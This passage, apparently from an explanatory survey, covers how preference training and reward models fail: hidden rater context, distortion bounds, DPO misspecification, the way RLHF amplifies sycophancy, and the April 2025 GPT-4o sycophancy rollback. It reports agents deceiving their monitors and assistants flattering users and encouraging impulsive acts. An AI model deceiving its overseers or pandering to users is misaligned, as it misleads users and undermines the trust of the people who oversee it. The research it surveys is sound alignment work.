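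Li and colleagues tested the method on role-playing, web search and online shopping, with agents of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Compared with the strongest alternative, it reduced deception in role-playing by 26.0% more, and it raised the rate of tasks completed without deception by 15.3% in search and 39.8% in shopping. The gains persisted when the monitor was a notably weaker model than the agent. The method doesn't need a model of what raters believe, but it does need a complete record of the agent's actions. The model that checks the claims can make mistakes, as long as the mistakes are too small to make a false report score better than a true one.

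## Chat assistants trained on one score for many raters

Raters who see everything an assistant did can still disagree about it. Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one reward model to them, as if a single person had made every choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what this model learns. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. This can be the rater's identity, the instructions they followed, something only they could see, or an error of judgement. The habit in the lunch example would also count.

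### What a pooled score measures

One of their examples is an assistant that advises students on paying for college. Users compare an answer that mentions the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, with an answer that covers something else. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and prefer the other answer by 1 unit, while 20% have low incomes and prefer the Pell Grant answer by 10 units. On average, the Pell Grant answer is better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units.

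If everyone picks the answer they prefer, the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model scores it ln 4 ≈ 1.39 lower than the other answer. An assistant trained on this score stops mentioning the grant. The score would be the same if the minority preferred the grant answer by 1,000 units, because their choices show which answer they prefer but not by how much.

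Raters' random mistakes give a little information about how strong their preferences are. If the raters are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, high-income users choose the grant answer 27% of the time, while low-income users almost never choose the other answer. The grant answer then loses only 58% of the comparisons, and its score is 0.34 lower than the other answer's. It would win if the high-income majority's preference were weaker than about 0.51.

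With more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, which is each answer's average win rate in comparisons with the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this assuming unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. This holds because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, and an answer with a higher score has a higher predicted rate.

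The result can differ from both the average value and the majority's choice. Suppose the raters fall into two groups and always pick the answer they prefer:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of raters | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to 40% of raters | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Answer A has the highest average value, and a majority of raters prefers it to each of the others. The reward model still scores B highest, because everyone prefers B to C. If raters had not been shown C, the model would have scored A highest. How the model ranks two answers therefore depends on which other answers are in the dataset.

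Raters can also gain by lying, a well-known weakness of the Borda count in elections. If the larger group pretended to prefer C to B, B's share would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would come first with 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling is harmless when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently of the others, because the learned ranking then normally matches the ranking by average value. They also prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone. In the Pell Grant example, the data can be identical whether the minority cares slightly or enormously. A rule that gave more weight to strong preferences could let the people with the most extreme preferences dominate.

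### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested these ideas on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters compared pairs of chatbot answers. The raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. When a reward model is trained on both halves, its input doesn't include which criterion the rater used.

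They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One answer in each pair was safe and the other gave the harmful help. They also checked how often each model agreed with raters about which of two answers to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
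|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness did no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer. The standard model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time, since that answer is usually the more "helpful" one.

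The last two rows show the proposed remedy, distributional preference learning. The model gives each answer a range of possible scores, and a wide range suggests that raters were applying different standards. The cautious version ranks answers by a score near the bottom of the range, the 1st percentile. It preferred harmful answers roughly half as often as the standard model did. Without cautious ranking, the distributional model did worse than the standard one. In a second version, which assumed normally distributed scores, cautious ranking reduced the preference for harmful answers from 30.5% to 20.3%.

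The method also detected that the data was mixed, without being given that information. The answers themselves explained 63% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 53% for harmlessness alone, but 41% for the combined data. These tests were on reward models, not on assistants trained with them. Caution suits a conflict between helpfulness and harm, but it can also penalise an answer that divides raters for reasons unrelated to harm.

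### How much average value can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how badly a training method can serve its users on average. They assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and compares answers by the Boltzmann rule with the same β. A method's distortion is

distortion = best achievable average value / average value of the trained policy

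in the worst case over all possible groups of users, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best policy.

Besides RLHF, they study direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Nash learning from human feedback. DPO trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Nash learning looks for a policy whose answers win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted policy. It needs only the win rates between pairs of answers and never scores answers individually.

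The bounds depend on how far training may move the language model from its starting point. In the table, D stands for (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)), which is close to β/2 when β is large.

| Method | No limit on how far the model moves | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | At most D², and at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β |

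If a user picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. Nash learning then guarantees at least about 43% of the best average value, while RLHF without a limit guarantees at least about 18%.

More reliable raters make these guarantees worse, because their choices reveal less about how much they care. As β approaches 0, D approaches 1.

No method can guarantee a distortion below D if each user makes only one comparison. For example, suppose β = 4.6 and 2.3% of users value one answer at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values that answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. The first answer is worth 0.023 on average and the others 0.0098 each, but every comparison is equally likely to go either way, so the data can't show which answer is best on average. If each user makes several comparisons, a method could look for patterns within one user's choices. In that case,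 the bound applies only to methods, such as RLHF and Nash learning, that rarely select an answer that loses to every other one.

The exponential result for RLHF also requires that the answers people compare differ from those the assistant can give. Suppose 95% of users value answer Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, and the other 5% value only Y, at 1. Z appears in the comparisons 50 times as often as X or Y. With β = 4.6, X beats Z in 4.8% of comparisons and Y beats Z in 5.9%, so the reward model scores Y above X. This does harm only if the assistant can't give Z, for example because the original language model almost never produces it and the assistant has to stay close to that model. RLHF then chooses Y, which is worth 0.05 on average, over X, which is worth 0.19. Nash learning chooses X, because people who compare X and Y directly prefer X 68% of the time.

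RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, fits the same Bradley-Terry model to people's votes between chatbots. Gölz and colleagues note that this problem could affect the leaderboard because it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

These are worst cases. The exponential example doesn't apply when people compare answers drawn from the language model's own starting distribution. For that case, Gölz and colleagues know only that the distortion can reach about β, and they leave the true figure open. They also point out that a high average doesn't make a policy fair to everyone.

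### When the language model can't express the reward

Gölz and colleagues treat DPO as equivalent to RLHF because they assume that training can give every answer any probability. Under that assumption, the best policy for a given reward multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / w), where w is the weight of the penalty for drifting, and then rescales. Read backwards, this gives

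reward = w × ln(new probability / original probability) + a constant

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model to fit the comparisons. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so making one answer more likely also changes the probability of others. Some reward functions then don't correspond to any policy the network can represent.

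*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then learns the closest reward function the network can express. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, as in Berk's theorem, with each pair weighted here by how often it appears in the data.

Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model starts with equal probabilities and has one adjustable number, w, which raises the first answer's probability and lowers the second's, or does the reverse. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. Raters prefer the first, so DPO raises its probability, which makes the second and best answer less likely. With w = 1, the best answer's probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. If most comparisons had been between the first and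 second answers, DPO would have moved the model in the right direction.

The raters in this example follow Bradley-Terry exactly and supply unlimited data, so the failure comes entirely from the network. RLHF with a correctly learned reward would have improved the same one-parameter model, because it evaluates how each change affects all three answers.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a variant of DPO that adds an adjustable number for each answer in the training data. These numbers account for the part of the reward that the network can't represent. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on general chat preferences and then tested it on multiple-choice questions in many subjects. DPO raised its accuracy from 25.4% to 27.1%, and AuxDPO raised it to 39.3%.

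Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that a low training loss doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, for DPO or for separate reward models. If two answers are so similar that a network can barely give them different scores, it can rank them in the wrong order and still have nearly the lowest possible loss. Mistakes between near-synonyms do little harm, but they show that the loss doesn't reliably measure ranking errors. Mohri and Zhong restore the guarantee by requiring a minimum gap between the two scores, which they make smaller for answers with similar meanings.

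### A taste for agreement

A pooled score can go wrong when raters disagree, and also when many of them share a bias, which adding more raters doesn't fix. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false or unwise, often increases during training on human preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when to expect this increase.

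They start with a fixed reward model and a question that contains a false belief. Training to maximise the reward, with the usual penalty for drifting, multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(t × reward) and rescales. Here t is the strength of optimisation, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. Agreement becomes more common exactly when

average of exp(t × reward) over agreeing answers > the same average over correcting answers

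with both averages taken over the original model's answers. When t is small, it is enough to compare the average rewards.

Suppose the original model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and every answer that agrees scores 1 point higher than every answer that corrects it. Training raises the rate of agreement to 40% at t = 1, 65% at t = 2 and 83% at t = 3. A model that never agreed originally would be unaffected, because it would have no agreeing answers for training to amplify.

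Stronger optimisation can also reverse the effect on agreement, because the exponential gives great weight to the highest scores. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 10% of correcting answers score 5 and the rest score 0. Weak optimisation then increases agreement because agreeing answers have the higher average, but strong optimisation reduces it by favouring the corrections that score 5.

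### From biased comparisons to a biased reward

The reward model learns its bias from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average these over the original model's answers. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, this average equals the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers, so a positive value means weak optimisation will increase sycophancy.

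Raters can choose agreement over correction more often than not even when the average log-odds favor correction. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10%, perhaps because they are excessively flattering, win only 2% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are about −0.02 because the few heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

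The link can fail when the raters' choices don't fit Bradley-Terry. In the paper's counterexample, answers a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct them. Raters choose a over c 41.4% of the time and c over d 5.6% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of choosing a over d should be the sum of the log-odds of these two choices, so raters should choose a over d about 4% of the time, but they do so 12.6% of the time.

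Answer d also beats a and c easily but loses to b 98% of the time, and no single score for d can fit all three results. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.316, but the best-fitting reward model scores agreement 0.066 lower than correction. The misspecification happens to help here, but if we swap the labels so that a and b are the corrections, raters favour correction on the paper's measure and the reward model favours agreement.

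Shapira and colleagues also prove that if raters' bias toward agreement is large enough, the reward model will favour agreement even when its predictions are inaccurate. Suppose the true and predicted probabilities for these mixed pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the predictions are wrong by ε on average. The reward model must then favour agreement whenever the average log-odds of raters choosing agreement exceed ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the threshold is 0.22, which corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 55% of the time.

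It is less certain why the raters are biased. They may prefer answers that seem supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. They may also share the false belief, so an answer that agrees with it looks correct to them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, but they didn't test this.

### Measuring the bias in reward models

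They tested how often existing reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They used factual questions to which an earlier study had added a mistaken suggestion from the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

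Agreement had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the questions with each of the three reward models. To test whether this predicts behaviour, Shapira and colleagues sampled several answers from another language model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, the kept answer became more sycophantic on questions where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. That language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

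The selection test supports the account of optimisation, but it doesn't show that biased raters caused the bias in the rewards, because the experiments didn't measure the raters' choices. Style may also explain part of the 30–40% figure. A model told to support the user probably writes more warmly and hedges less than one told to check the facts, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length. On most questions, the reward models favoured correction.

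As a remedy, the paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = max(0, (1/t) × ln(average of exp(t × reward) for agreement / the same for correction))

In the example with a constant gap of 1, the penalty is 1, and the rate of agreement stays at the original 20%. Of all the policies that don't increase agreement, the resulting policy is closest to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced, so it keeps as much as possible of what else the model learned in training. The penalty doesn't remove any sycophancy the model had at the start.

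Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with this correction, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a system picked the best of several answers. To use the correction, a developer needs a reliable detector of agreement, because a model trained against an imperfect one may learn to agree in ways it misses. The developer must also know which beliefs are false, because a general penalty would discourage the assistant from agreeing with users who are right.

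### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

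OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the use of memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

These ratings usually come from the people who asked the questions, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest in that situation. Their condition also shows how adding a useful signal can lead to flattery being rewarded overall. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the existing signals and 2 points higher on user ratings. The flattering answer then gets the higher total if user ratings have more than half the weight of the existing signals.

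Several checks failed to stop the release:

- **Offline evaluations**, which test a model on prepared datasets, generally looked good. None of those used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy.
- **A/B tests**, in which a small share of users tried the new model, suggested that people liked it. Such tests look at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they reward much the same approval as the new training signal.
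- **Expert testers** weren't asked to look for sycophancy. Some reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and others were more concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable figures, and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI could report the added signal, the test results and the decision to release directly, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. It first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did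 so broadly. Neither account describes retraining the model without one of the changes, which would be the most direct way to measure each one's effect.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and more weight for hands-on testing. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in the feedback used for training. That change addresses the weakness found in the simulated shopping experiments of Liang and colleagues, where raters judged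 an assistant more accurately after seeing the results of its advice.

### Sycophancy in late 2026

Sycophancy was still a problem in 2026 models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a November paper that surveys recent measurements, reports Cheng and colleagues' finding that AI systems giving relationship advice endorse users' actions more often than other people do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* article which reported that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

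Researchers now measure several kinds of sycophancy separately. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026) uses three tests to track sycophancy through the stages of training. The first counts how often a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one when the user objects. Cases where an objection leads the model to correct a mistake have to be counted separately, because a model that never changed its answer would do well on this test but would never correct its mistakes. In the second test, users describe their background and beliefs before asking the model to take a side in philosophy, politics or language research. The third measures whether the model protects a user's self-image in social and moral dilemmas.

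A model can improve on one of these tests without improving on the others, so no single rate describes how sycophantic current assistants are. Researchers are also still studying at which stage of training the behaviour arises, including in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). The answer affects the remedy. Removing the bias may be enough if the behaviour comes from biased comparisons, but if the model already had it, the comparisons would have to favour correction to reduce it.
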